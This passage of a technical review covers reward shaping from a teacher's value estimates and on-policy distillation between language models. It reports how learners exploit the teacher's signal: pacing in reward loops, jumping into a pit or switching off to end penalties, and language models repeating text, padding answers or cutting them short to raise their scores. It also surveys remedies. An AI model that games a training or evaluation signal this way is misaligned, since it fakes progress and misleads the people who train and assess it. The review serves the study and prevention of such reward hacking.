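A loop can still incur the smallest total penalty. Suppose a half-trained teacher's top-rated moves lead back and forth between two squares, and γ is 0.9. A hunter that follows them forever loses 10 points in total. To escape, it must make one move the teacher disfavours, for −11, and then three more moves to catch the prey. That route loses 12.7 points, so the hunter keeps pacing. With γ = 1 it would leave, because the total penalty for pacing would grow without limit.

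Penalties can also make ending the episode early attractive. Suppose the hunter's game, which normally ends only with a catch, also has a pit next to the hunter. If the hunter falls in, it loses 25 points and the episode ends. The prey stands still 16 squares away, and because the hunter is exploring, one move in ten goes the wrong way. The hunter needs 20 moves on average to catch the prey and loses 19 points doing so. Without a teacher, the chase is therefore better than the pit.

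With an any-deviation penalty of 10, the hunter's average of two wrong moves per chase brings the total loss from the chase to 39. Jumping into the pit loses 35, even if the program penalises the jump as well. The jump is now the better choice, because the hunter incurs that loss once and receives no further penalties.

Whether a learner does this depends on the algorithm. Q-learning wouldn't in the long run, because it values each move as if the hunter will make only the best moves afterwards. Sarsa, which Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle, can, because it learns from the moves the learner actually makes, including the random ones. A learner that sees too little of the state to avoid mistakes has the same problem, even after exploration stops.

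### States the teacher never visited

Penalties from the teacher's Q also depend on which states the teacher visited. If the program skips rows whose values are all equal, none of the three penalties applies in a state the teacher never visited, so the learner can make any number of mistakes there without penalty.

This lets the learner avoid penalties by staying in the unvisited part of the grid. Suppose the hunter again makes one wrong move in ten and starts 16 squares from the prey, but now γ = 0.9 and there is no pit. Without penalties, it loses about 8.6 points by chasing the prey and 10 by wandering forever, so it should chase. The any-deviation penalty raises the loss from chasing to about 17.3. If the hunter starts at the edge of an unvisited region, it then does better to stay inside, where it still loses only 10 by wandering.

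States that the teacher visited only a few times can be worse than those it never visited. Suppose the teacher's table started at zero and the teacher tried three of the four moves in some state once each, with a step size of 0.1. Those three entries are about −0.1 or lower and the fourth is still 0, so the top-rated move is the one the teacher never tried. An any-deviation penalty subtracts 10 points whenever the hunter picks one of the other three moves, one of which may well be the best. The proportional penalty is smaller, about 1 point if the entries are at −0.1.

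A bonus for top-rated moves would have the opposite effect in unvisited states. If the program counts all tied moves as top-rated, the hunter earns a bonus for every move it makes in a state whose row is four zeros. With a bonus of 10 and 1 point deducted per step, wandering through such states forever is worth 90 points at γ = 0.9, nearly twice as much as looping beside the prey.

### A small error that is the same everywhere

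The learner can also loop or end the task early if the teacher's judgements are all slightly too high or too low. Knox and colleagues found this in a method that learns a reward from people's preferences between pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. The method finds a function whose total over each clip best explains those preferences, and designers usually treat this function as a reward.

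Knox and colleagues argue that people compare clips by how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. If so, the method learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function. The exact advantage is 0 for the best action in every state, and using it as the reward would do no harm because it equals the environment reward shaped with the optimal value function. In tests on 100 small grid worlds, Q-learning learned faster even from an approximate advantage than from the true reward.

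The comparisons can't determine the function's overall level. If the two clips are equally long, adding 0.01 to the value of every step raises both totals by the same amount and leaves the preference unchanged. The best action may then earn 0.01 or −0.01 instead of 0, depending on chance during training.

In Czarnecki and colleagues' corridor, with no discounting, the exact advantage of every step between the two ends is 0. If each step earns 0.01 too much, the learner can pace back and forth, collecting 0.01 per step without limit, while reaching the goal earns 0.01 once and ends the episode.

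An error in the other direction makes a learner stop when it should continue. Suppose a robot should patrol forever, with a reward of 0 per step, and receives −5 for switching itself off. If each step's reward is 0.01 too low, the total penalty for patrolling grows without limit, so switching off for −5.01 becomes the better choice. Discounting limits this penalty. With γ = 0.99, it would total only 1 point, and the error would have to exceed about 0.05 per step before the robot switched itself off.

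Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds without discounting. They compared a learner that maximised the total of the learned advantages with an agent that took the action with the highest advantage in each state. A constant error doesn't change the second agent's choices, because it shifts the advantages of all actions in a state equally. The researchers predicted that which agent did better would depend on the loop with the highest total advantage. The learner would avoid ending the episode if that total was positive and seek the end if it was negative.

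The two agents scored differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and 73 of those matched the prediction. In the other two runs, both agents were close to optimal. So the error usually did no harm in these small worlds, but when it mattered, its direction was predictable. The researchers couldn't say in advance which sign the best loop would have.

They tried two corrections. The first was to add steps from after the end of an episode to the clips, all with a reward of 0, which gives the method a fixed point of comparison. This moved the highest value in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

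The second was to subtract the highest value in each state from all the values in that state, so that the best action earns 0. This removed every difference between the two agents in the 90 grid worlds. Knox and colleagues still advise against it for human preferences, because the subtraction could change which behaviour is best if people do compare total rewards.

That objection doesn't apply to a teacher whose Q is already known. The proportional penalty makes the same subtraction, so an error shared by a whole row cancels. If a designer instead trains separate networks for Q and V and uses their difference as the reward, their errors need not cancel. If V is too low by 0.01 everywhere, each step earns 0.01 too much, and the learner again has a reason to keep the episode going.

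## What happens when teacher and learner are language models?

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability at each step. A teacher model can therefore score a learner model's writing token by token, much as the teacher's Q-table scored the hunter's moves. The logarithm of the teacher's probability is a penalty very close to Reid's proportional one. This penalty is also easy to exploit. In experiments from 2026, small models kept getting high scores from their teachers by repeating themselves, or by writing far too much or too little.

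### Log-probability as a soft advantage

As before, the state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-answer token or reaches a length limit. Appending a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so the transitions are not random, unlike those in the hunter's game.

The link to Q comes from entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. Here the agent maximises its reward plus β times the entropy of its policy, which measures how random its choices are. Kwon and colleagues give the best policy for this objective. With the temperature β written out, it is

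π(a|s) = exp( [Q(s,a) − V(s)] / β )

where V is the softened maximum introduced earlier. If the teacher's policy has this form, taking logarithms gives

log π_T(a|s) = [Q_T(s,a) − V_T(s)] / β

The teacher's log-probability for a token is the teacher's advantage for that token divided by the temperature. It is never positive, because the softened maximum of the Q-values is at least as high as the highest Q-value.

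For the hunter's earlier row of −3, −3, −4 and −5, V is about −2.08 at β = 1, so the log-probabilities are −0.92, −0.92, −1.92 and −2.92. The proportional penalty with C = 1 would change the reward by 0, 0, −1 and −2. The gaps between moves are the same, but with log-probabilities even the best moves lose 0.92.

In general, a log-probability is a proportional penalty with weight 1/β plus a second penalty that is the same for every action in the state. The second penalty is large where the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens and close to zero where it puts nearly all of it on one. If the teacher's log-probability were the whole reward, the learner would do best by steering toward text that the teacher can easily predict, whatever its subject.

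The log-probability also has a direct link to potentials. With γ = 1 and no random transitions, Q_T(s,a) is r_T(s,a) + V_T(s′), so

β log π_T(a|s) = r_T(s,a) + V_T(s′) − V_T(s)

where r_T is the reward for which the teacher's policy would be the best one. The last two terms are potential-based shaping, so any distortion has to come from r_T. Some r_T exists for any set of probabilities, including those of a model that has never seen the task, and nothing guarantees that it is high for correct answers.

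### The signal in on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the learner answers a prompt and the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token of that answer. Each token then receives the signal

A_t = log π_T(y_t|s_t) − log π_L(y_t|s_t)

where y_t is the token the learner wrote and π_L is the learner's policy. Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. The method has become a standard part of training, and Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, list Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers have used it.

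For example, if the teacher gives a token a probability of 50% and the learner gives it 25%, the signal is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.1% and the learner gives it 50%, the signal is −6.2. The signal has no lower limit, because the teacher's probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

The formula includes the learner's own log-probability because of the entropy term. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* that maximising the teacher's log-probability plus the learner's entropy is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the learner's probabilities are from the teacher's. Averaged over the tokens the learner might write at a given point, A_t equals minus this divergence. If the two models' probabilities match, the entropy term cancels the average penalty from the teacher's log-probability, so the average of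 A_t is zero. Otherwise it is negative.

Implementations differ in how they combine these signals over an answer. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods. The first credits each token with the sum of its own signal and all later ones, which matches the divergence between whole answers. The second credits each token with its own signal alone. This is biased, because it ignores how a token affects the rest of the answer, but it is much less noisy. For an answer of T tokens, the paper's worst-case bound on the variance of the update grows as T⁴ with the first method and as T² with the second.

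Fu and colleagues also compared learning from the immediate signal alone with learning from the sum of all future signals on a toy problem, in which a small network had to move a point along a line to a target. Learners that used only the immediate signal moved toward the target, while those that used the sum often drifted and settled elsewhere. Using only the immediate signal amounts to a discount factor of zero, as in Knox and Stone's work with human feedback.

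Many implementations then average the signals over the length of the answer. Some also cap very large values, or compare the two models on a short list of the teacher's most likely tokens rather than only on the token the learner generated. These choices affect which shortcuts the learner can exploit.

### Using the teacher's V instead

Kwon and colleagues tested their value-difference reward with two LLaMA models, an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 1-billion-parameter learner. The teacher had learned from pairs of better and worse answers through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model's probabilities to favour the better answer in each pair. The learner also trained on such pairs, with the value differences added to the DPO reward.

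On MT-Bench, a set of questions on which another language model grades the answers, the learner scored 3.97. A learner trained with DPO and no teacher scored 3.70, and the teacher scored 5.74. When the researchers used the teacher's log-probabilities as the extra reward, the learner scored 3.43, worse than with no teacher.

Policy invariance probably doesn't explain this result, even though the result seems to support it. The DPO loss depends only on the total reward of each answer. Summed over an answer, the value differences reduce to V at the end minus V at the prompt. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so its value cancels and only the teacher's V at the two endings is left. If those values were zero, as Grześ's condition requires, the shaping reward would drop out of the loss and the teacher would have no effect.

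Other results in the paper suggest that the choice of V matters more than the form of the reward. A reward that used the teacher's average Q in each state as its potential had the same potential-based form but scored 3.45, about as low as the log-probabilities. When Kwon and colleagues ranked the answers in each pair by total value difference, the preferred answer ranked higher in only 25.8% of pairs, compared with 19.6% for log-probabilities and the 50% expected from guessing. They did not test weak or badly matched teachers.

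### High scores for long and useless answers

On-policy distillation can work very well. Cui and colleagues used it to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The teacher was a version of the same model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. The learner's accuracy on the 2024–2026 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%.

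The learner did not seem to gain any new abilities, however. The original model solved 73 of the problems at least once, given 256 attempts at each and up to 1,024 where the result was in doubt. The trained model solved 65 of those 73 in 256 attempts, and none that the original could not. Training did raise the success rate on 90.6% of the problems that the original could already solve. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, where the untrained model caught up as the number of attempts grew toward 1,024.

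If distillation mostly changes how often the learner gives answers it could already give, the result depends heavily on which of those answers the teacher prefers. Cui and colleagues examined this with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, as the learner. Other researchers had reported this pairing as a failure.

Before any distillation, the learner's answers were ranked by their average signal and split into ten groups. In the successful pairing, answers in the top-ranked group were shorter and more often correct. In the failed pairing, the top-ranked group had the longest and most repetitive answers, which were almost never correct.

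Training then amplified these preferences. After 100 rounds, 99.4% of the learner's answers hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens, and 38% were severely repetitive. Of the teacher's answers, 2.1% hit the limit and none were severely repetitive. The learner's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, still well below the teacher's 19.6%. The loss converged as smoothly as in the successful run, so the training curves showed no sign of the problem.

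So a teacher that writes well can still evaluate a learner's writing poorly, because the learner's odd answers are rare in the teacher's own output and the probabilities it assigns to them may mean very little. The hunter's teacher had a similar problem in states it had visited only a few times, where the values in its table were unreliable.

Cui and colleagues tried two remedies without changing the teacher. One was to leave out of the updates any answer that reached the length limit, which raised average accuracy on four sets of competition problems from 10.16% to 13.24%. This removed about 90% of the answers from training, so most of the answers the teacher had been scoring were apparently worthless or harmful. The gain was similar with a 30-billion-parameter teacher (2.58 points) but only 0.51 points with an 8-billion-parameter one, where accuracy fell on two of the four sets.

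The other remedy was a warm-up, in which the learner first trained on worked examples. The learner then rarely wrote the answers that the teacher overrated, and the collapse never began. It reached 16.38%, though part of that lead came from its better start.

### Loops that win the teacher's agreement

Yu and colleagues explain why a teacher would score such text highly. Language models are good at continuing patterns, so if a sentence has already appeared sixteen times in a row, even a model that would never have started repeating it can sensibly predict a seventeenth. The teacher scores each token given everything the learner has written so far, so a learner stuck in a loop leads the teacher to predict more repetition.

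The hunter could not do this. It could move to a different square, but its moves didn't alter the teacher's opinion of any square.

In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with Qwen3-8B as its teacher. On a fixed set of mathematics problems, the share of answers containing loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after. One answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. In another, the learner kept writing "You are a helpful assistant", and both models assigned the highest probability to the same next token every time.

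To measure the effect directly, one experiment used texts that contained the repeated passages different numbers of times. Sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence between teacher and learner by a factor of 63, and the teacher became more certain about what would come next. When the teacher continued the learner's loops, always choosing its most likely token, it kept repeating in 93% of cases.

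In a loop of this kind, the text keeps growing, so the learner never returns to the same state as it would in a grid world's positive reward cycle, and the signal approaches zero instead of adding up to a positive total. But a loop can still have a higher average signal than ordinary reasoning, which usually gets a negative signal because the learner's probabilities don't match the teacher's.

The learner also doesn't have to plan its way into a loop. Its discount factor is zero, so each update uses only the immediate signal, and the learner can't accept a penalty now for the sake of later rewards, as a hunter with γ near 1 would. It probably enters a loop by accident, as it did in a sixth of its answers before training, and stays because the teacher's signal gives it no incentive to leave.

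The remedy of Yu and colleagues, which they call TIDE, ignores the places where teacher and learner already agree. It makes two kinds of correction:

- At the 20% of positions where the learner most overrates the token it wrote, TIDE replaces A_t with 2(exp(A_t/2) − 1), which never falls below −2. Without a bound of this kind, the most negative 1% of tokens accounted for nearly half of the update.
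- At the 20% of positions where the learner most neglects the teacher's 16 favourite tokens, TIDE trains the learner on those tokens directly. Waiting for the learner to write them would take too long, since their median probability was about 0.02%.

Average accuracy over nine sets of mathematics problems rose from 6.9% with ordinary on-policy distillation to 20.3%. The average answer shrank from 22,395 tokens to 7,294, and the share of answers without a clearly marked result fell from 65.5% to 5.4%. (The abstract gives a 3.6-fold reduction in length, but these figures give about 3.1.)

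Both corrections contributed. Training only on the most mismatched positions, without the bound or the favourite tokens, raised accuracy to 14.6% but made the answers even longer (29,700 tokens). Training only on the 60% of positions where the models agreed most barely helped, with accuracy at 7.2%.

The comparison with ordinary distillation overstates TIDE's benefit, because ordinary distillation did not improve this learner. A learner rewarded only for correct final answers reached 16.3%, and the best competing form of distillation reached 18.3% with shorter answers than TIDE's. In a better matched pair of models, TIDE beat ordinary distillation by only one percentage point, 46.7% to 45.7%.

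Other evidence suggests that agreement with the teacher is a poor measure of progress. In the experiments in *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), the method with the highest success rate during training, 53.9%, ended with the lowest agreement between teacher and learner, 57.3%. The other methods ended with between 62.5% and 78.1% agreement. But the most successful method also used about three times as many teacher tokens, so some of its success may be due to more teaching.

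### Padding an answer or cutting it short

Wang and colleagues traced another set of failures to averaging the signals over tokens. Suppose the learner's reasoning goes wrong and the signals for its first 200 tokens add up to −100, an average of −0.5. If the learner then adds 800 tokens of filler with signals close to zero, the average rises to about −0.1, which cuts the penalty to about a fifth without correcting any of the mistakes.

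The opposite trick works when an answer starts well. A stock opening, such as a sentence announcing that the problem is about to be solved, can earn a positive average because the teacher would have written much the same. The reasoning that follows is more likely to lower that average, so the learner can protect it by ending the answer right after the opening, without attempting the problem.

When a Qwen3-4B model trained with reinforcement learning taught Qwen3-1.7B, the learner's answers grew during training until they reached the length limit. When a similarly trained 1.7-billion-parameter model taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the learner came to write extremely short answers. In both cases the average signal rose while accuracy fell, so these are the clearest examples here of reward hacking.

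Summing the signals instead would remove the benefit of padding but strengthen the incentive to stop early. The expected signal at each position is never positive, so every further token lowers the expected total unless the learner matches its teacher perfectly. The hunter that jumped into a pit to escape further penalties had the same incentive.

Wang and colleagues kept the averaging but reduced the extreme signals. They either clipped A_t to a fixed range or compressed it to sign(A_t) × log(1 + |A_t|), which shrinks large values but preserves the tokens' ranking by A_t. The table compares this compression with the bound in TIDE and with a third formula, 2 tanh(A_t/2), from *DiffGate* (Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh, 2026).

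| Probability from teacher and learner | A_t | TIDE's bound | Log compression | 2 tanh(A_t/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | −0.69 | −0.59 | −0.53 | −0.67 |
| 0.1% and 50% | −6.21 | −1.91 | −1.98 | −1.99 |
| 0.0001% and 50% | −13.12 | −2.00 | −2.65 | −2.00 |

All three formulas leave mild disagreements nearly unchanged and stop a few strong ones from dominating the update. Only log compression has no lower limit.

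The gains were modest. With the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, the average over seven sets of problems rose from 28.1% to 28.6% with clipping and to 30.4% with compression. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, it rose from 26.7% to 28.1% with clipping and barely changed with compression. Neither correction changes the division by the number of tokens, so padding still dilutes any remaining penalty, although Wang and colleagues say their corrections eliminate the exploitation of length.

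The stronger teacher was worse for this learner, even though it scored 65.4% on the problems itself, against 50.2% for the smaller teacher. To find out why, the researchers subtracted the average signal on the learner's wrong answers from the average on its correct ones. For the stronger teacher the difference was negative, meaning that wrong answers received a higher signal on average. A more capable version of the learner did better with the stronger teacher, so the problem was the match between the two models. It is unclear how much the stronger teacher harmed the original learner, whose accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed near 2% according to the text but is listed as 13.5% in the results table for what appears to be the same setting.

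Tiwari and colleagues tested more directly whether disagreement with the teacher indicates a wrong answer. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and a distilled Qwen3-1.7B as the learner, they measured how well the average disagreement separates wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.50 and 0.49 in mathematics and 0.60 in programming. Within a wrong answer, the largest disagreements could fall on ordinary words instead of on the decisive mistake.

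The main reward therefore came from a program that checked each final answer. The teacher's bounded signal applied only to answers that failed, and it counted most on problems where all of the learner's attempts had failed, because a reward based on comparing attempts gives no guidance there. Compared with the checker's reward alone, this raised programming accuracy by 1.7 and 1.8 points for two sizes of learner. Mathematics accuracy changed by no more than half a point, but the chance of solving a mathematics problem at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.1 and 3.9 points.

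### Carrying on after the answer

Fu and colleagues describe a learner, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that kept writing after it had effectively solved its problem. The teacher, OpenThinker3-7B, was a version of the same model trained on long worked solutions, and it still gave a high probability to connecting words and another round of checking. Later the learner repeated the word "wait" and eventually drifted into garbled text in another language, much of which the teacher still rated as likely.

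Part of this may come from the teacher's training. A model trained on long solutions predicts long solutions, and a learner rewarded with its log-probabilities picks up the same tendency. In that case the learner is copying a style more than exploiting an error, although the result is equally wasteful. Fu and colleagues present these examples as a case study and don't report how often the behaviour occurred.

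Their remedy compares the two models on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, instead of only on the token the learner wrote. They also kept the learner from sampling very unlikely tokens, which could lead to text the teacher couldn't judge well. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 36.4% to 41.7%. The untrained learner had scored 28.2% and the teacher 56.0%.

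A simpler fix achieved much of that improvement. The two models sometimes split the same text into different tokens, especially the markers that open and close a passage of reasoning, so the teacher penalised the learner for good text. When Fu and colleagues ignored those markers and kept the ordinary signal, accuracy reached 40.7%. The wider comparison did not help on its own. On the 2024 AIME problems, it scored 17.7% without the restriction on unlikely tokens and 23.6% with it, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary signal.

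The benefit was larger when the learner alternated between mathematics and a text-based household game. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 34.8% to 41.7%, and success in the game from 90.6% to 95.3%. The answers also became shorter, which is consistent with the learner rambling less, but the study did not measure this directly.

### Does fresh text prevent teacher hacking?

A year earlier, there was reason to think on-policy distillation was safe from this kind of failure. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) looked for what they called teacher hacking, in which a learner gets closer to its teacher while moving away from what the teacher is supposed to represent.

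Normally no one can measure the distance to the truth, so the researchers used a model with 3 billion parameters as a stand-in for it. A teacher with 800 million parameters learned from this model's answers, and a learner with 250 million parameters then learned from the teacher. One of the tasks was to summarise news articles. The researchers measured distances on articles the learner had not seen in training, so that ordinary overfitting would not be mistaken for teacher hacking.

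When the learner made 50 passes through a fixed set of the teacher's summaries, it kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance to the true model fell at first and then rose. This distance never rose when either the teacher or the learner wrote new summaries throughout training. Stopping after one to three passes also avoided the rise. For a fixed total number of summaries, one summary each of many articles worked better than several summaries each of fewer articles.

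The 2026 results show that fresh text is not always enough to prevent exploitation. The learners of Cui, Yu, Wang and Fu all wrote new answers during training, and each of these groups found cases where the teacher rewarded bad ones. The trouble came from loops in the learner's own writing. New text from the teacher would have contained almost none. Tiapkin and colleagues found new text from either source safe, but the two can have very different effects.

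The learner's starting point probably explains much of the difference. Tiapkin and colleagues trained both teacher and learner on the true model's answers before distillation, so the learner already wrote in roughly the right way. Cui and colleagues' warm-up did something similar and prevented the collapse without changing the teacher.

Tiapkin and colleagues also used a different loss in their main experiments, the forward KL divergence. Unlike A_t, it penalises a learner for neglecting the teacher's preferred tokens even if the learner never writes them. Summaries are also much shorter than solutions to competition problems, which leaves less room for a loop to develop. No experiment here separates the effect of the loss from that of length.

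The warning about fixed data is still relevant, because generating new answers takes a lot of compute. In *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) collect the learner's answers and the teacher's scores once and reuse them throughout training. They note that this reuse also makes the teacher's errors persist. Their remedy uses the problems that the teacher solves correctly as a reference for what the learner can learn from the rest. It improved on ordinary reuse by up to 2.7 points, and training took about 22 GPU hours, compared with 36 to 48 for methods that generate new answers.

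### Scoring steps instead of tokens

A process reward model is a teacher that scores each step of a solution, usually a sentence or a line of working, while an outcome reward depends only on the final result. Step scores can show where a solution went wrong, but they can also reward a learner for steps that don't help solve the problem.

When the reward is the sum of positive step scores, a learner can increase it by padding its solution. Suppose a teacher model scores each step from 0 to 1. A correct solution with five steps at 0.8 gets 4.0, while a wrong solution with one bad step at 0.1 and nine harmless restatements of the problem at 0.9 gets 8.2. If the reward is instead the lowest step score, the correct solution gets 0.8 and the wrong one gets 0.1, and padding cannot raise either.

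In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum of the step scores with the minimum. Training with the sum collapsed almost immediately. With the minimum, learners matched the results of training on checked final answers in about 30% of the training steps. However, a response that is just one harmless remark can still score very well, because it contains no bad step. Learners did best when the final answers to a tenth of the problems were also checked.

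*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) scores a step by its progress, the change it makes in the probability of reaching a correct answer. This is measured by having a separate model, the prover, finish the solution from before and after the step. Progress is therefore the step's advantage under the prover's policy. Because the step fully determines the next state, progress is also the difference between the prover's values before and after the step. Exact progress scores for a whole solution thus add up to its final correctness minus a constant, so padding the solution with extra steps does not raise the total.

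The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak. Suppose an excellent prover solves a problem 98% of the time from the start and still 97% of the time after the learner has made a mistake, because it corrects the mistake. The penalty for that step is then only 0.01. With a middling prover whose success rate drops from 50% to 20%, the penalty for the same step is 0.30, a much clearer signal. A very weak prover is no use either, since it fails whatever the learner has written. As in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the most capable model isn't necessarily the best teacher.

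Process rewards can also fail outside mathematics. In October 2026, researchers training an agent to edit video reported that its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell, meaning that its steps scored better as its videos got worse. They also tried gradually removing the process reward during training. Step scores can guide the agent early on, when it rarely finishes a good video, and once they are gone, it is no longer rewarded for steps that would have scored well but don't improve the video.

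## How can a shaped reward be made harder to exploit?

The most reliable safeguard is to keep the teacher's advice out of the reward, use it only to influence the learner's choice of action, and withdraw it after a limited time. Designers who want the advice in the reward can choose a milder use of the teacher, such as the worst-action penalty or value gating, vary the teacher's weight during training, or screen the experiences that the learner trains on. These options are weaker, and none fully prevents all three main failures: reward cycles, performance capped at the teacher's level, and harm from the teacher's mistakes.

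### Turning any advice into a potential

Potential-based shaping prevents reward cycles, but it is an awkward way to give advice about actions. Suppose a designer wants to encourage action a in state s and sets Φ(s,a) = 1, with 0 everywhere else. With γ = 1, the look-ahead form gives that action a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1, which is a penalty. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to argue that a program should work out the potential. Its method, dynamic potential-based advice, accepts any bounded reward R_adv(s,a) from a teacher.

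The learner keeps a second table, Φ, which starts at zero and learns from the advice with its sign reversed:

Φ(s,a) ← Φ(s,a) + α_Φ [ −R_adv(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) ]

Here α_Φ is the second table's step size. The shaping reward on each step is F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′,a′) − Φ_t(s,a), where the subscripts mark the version of the table at each time. Once Φ has converged, Φ(s,a) equals −R_adv(s,a) plus the average of γΦ(s′,a′), so F equals R_adv(s,a) on average.

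Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid, where the learner starts in the top left corner and receives a reward only for reaching the bottom right one. The advice gave 1 point for every move right or down. A learner that received these points directly got worse during training because it found a reward cycle. With the experiment's γ of 0.99, the 38 moves of a direct route earn about 32 points, including 1 for the goal, while stepping right and left forever earns about 50. The learner with the dynamic potential avoided the cycle and learned much faster than one without advice.

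They also claimed that the method never changes the best policy. In their version of the telescoping sum, only −Φ_0(s,a) remains, from the table at the start of training. That table is all zeros, so the learner would not need to correct for anything when choosing an action. Brys and colleagues relied on this claim in their transfer experiments.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that the claim is wrong. The sum has to start at the moment of the choice, which leaves over the term −Φ_t(s,a), from the current table. The initial table gives the right correction only for the first move. On every later move, the learner has to add the current Φ_t(s,a) to its Q before comparing actions.

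Once Φ has settled, −Φ(s,a) is the total advice the learner can expect from then on. Without the correction, each action's value is too high by that total, just as it would be if the program had added the advice directly to the reward. In the long run, the uncorrected method is therefore no safer than the naive one it was meant to replace. The original experiments probably didn't reveal this because they used only helpful advice.

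Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a grid of four squares. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, and a hostile adviser gave 1 point for each move away from it. With the experiment's γ of 0.3, a learner beside the goal would earn 1 by stepping in, but 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, by stepping away and back forever. Over 50 runs, the uncorrected method did not converge to the best policy, even with more random exploration at the start. The corrected method did.

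The correction also removed the benefit of good advice. When the adviser rewarded moves toward the goal, the corrected learner learned more slowly than one with no adviser. Behboudian and colleagues explain that positive advice keeps pushing Φ further below zero. The learner's Q still reflects earlier, higher values of Φ, while the correction uses the latest and lowest one. The correction therefore subtracts more than the shaping reward added, which discourages the recommended moves.

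### Keeping the advice out of the reward

Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The learner trains its Q on the environment reward and trains Φ on the reversed advice as before. It combines the two only when it chooses an action, by picking the one with the highest

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a)

The weight ξ is 1 in the first episode and falls by 1/N after each episode until it reaches 0. (Behboudian and colleagues write C instead of N, but C is the penalty weight here.) After N episodes the adviser no longer has any influence, and the learner's Q has never included any of the adviser's points.

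With Reid's bonus for top-rated moves, the hunter might still run in loops during the early episodes under PIES, because Φ adds up future bonuses and can make a loop look attractive. But the loops would earn nothing in the hunter's Q, so it would have no reason to continue once ξ reached 0. In the long run, PIES deals with reward cycles, the teacher's ceiling and the teacher's mistakes for the same reason that a finite amount of bad advice did no lasting harm in Zhan and Taylor's proof. The learner does need to keep exploring after the advice ends, or it may never try the moves that a bad adviser steered it away from.

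On the four-square grid, PIES found the best policy with the hostile adviser and learned faster with the helpful one, though the speedup was small because the task is easy. The speedup was clearer on the 20-by-20 grid and in the pole-balancing task, where Behboudian and colleagues tested only helpful advice.

These results depend on choosing N to suit the adviser, which a designer usually can't do. Behboudian and colleagues tried N = 5, 10, 20 and 50 on the small grid and kept the value with the best learning curve for each adviser, which was 5 for the hostile adviser and 50 for the helpful one. A designer who knew that an adviser was hostile wouldn't use it at all. Behboudian and colleagues don't report how the learner did with the hostile adviser at N = 50, so the effect of a wrong guess is unknown. It shouldn't change the policy that the learner eventually reaches, but it could waste many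 episodes.

### Changing the teacher's weight during training

A designer can also fade a shaping reward that is part of the reward, but simply multiplying it by a falling weight w can break policy invariance. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* gives the form that preserves it:

F = γw_{k+1}Φ(s′) − w_kΦ(s)

In the correct form, each potential is multiplied by the value of w at the time the learner is in that state. If γ = 1 and one square has a potential of 100 while the rest have 0, a hunter under the naive form can gain 100 by stepping onto that square while w is 1, wait until w has fallen to 0.5, and lose only 50 when it leaves. Under the correct form, it loses the other 50 while it waits, so the visit earns nothing overall. A simpler solution is to change w only between episodes, which works as long as the potential is zero wherever an episode stops.

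Stored experiences cause a similar problem. Many learners with neural networks save past steps and train on them repeatedly, while the potential keeps changing. The program can use the two potentials it recorded at the time of the step or recompute both from the current version, but it must not mix old and new values. If every potential has risen by 5 since the steps were stored, recomputing only Φ(s′) adds 5γ points to each one, the kind of constant bonus that gave the hunter a reason to leave the prey free. With either consistent choice, the learner's target still changes during training, and the paper found no controlled comparison between the two.

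The weight can also depend on results. According to the same paper, Hu and colleagues (2020) adjusted it based on how it affected the environment reward, and their learners used helpful shaping rewards and ignored harmful ones. This protects against a bad teacher, but it needs a second, computationally intensive layer of optimisation, and it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays exactly the same. Of the 21 methods that the paper counts as changing an added reward during training, six respond to measured performance, and none of those six has this guarantee. According to the paper, a method could in principle have both properties.

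Forbes and colleagues (2025) use the learner's own value estimates to correct the shaping reward at each step, so that an action that is worse under the environment reward doesn't look best under the total reward. They designed the correction for rewards that encourage exploration, and it kept the benefit of those rewards in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier corrections had not. The correction is guaranteed to work only if training converges to a stable policy, and in practice it is only as good as the value estimates it uses.

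Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, tied the teacher's weight to safety. Their learner drives a simulated car that has to change lanes on a highway, and its training target includes

r + β log π_T(a|s)

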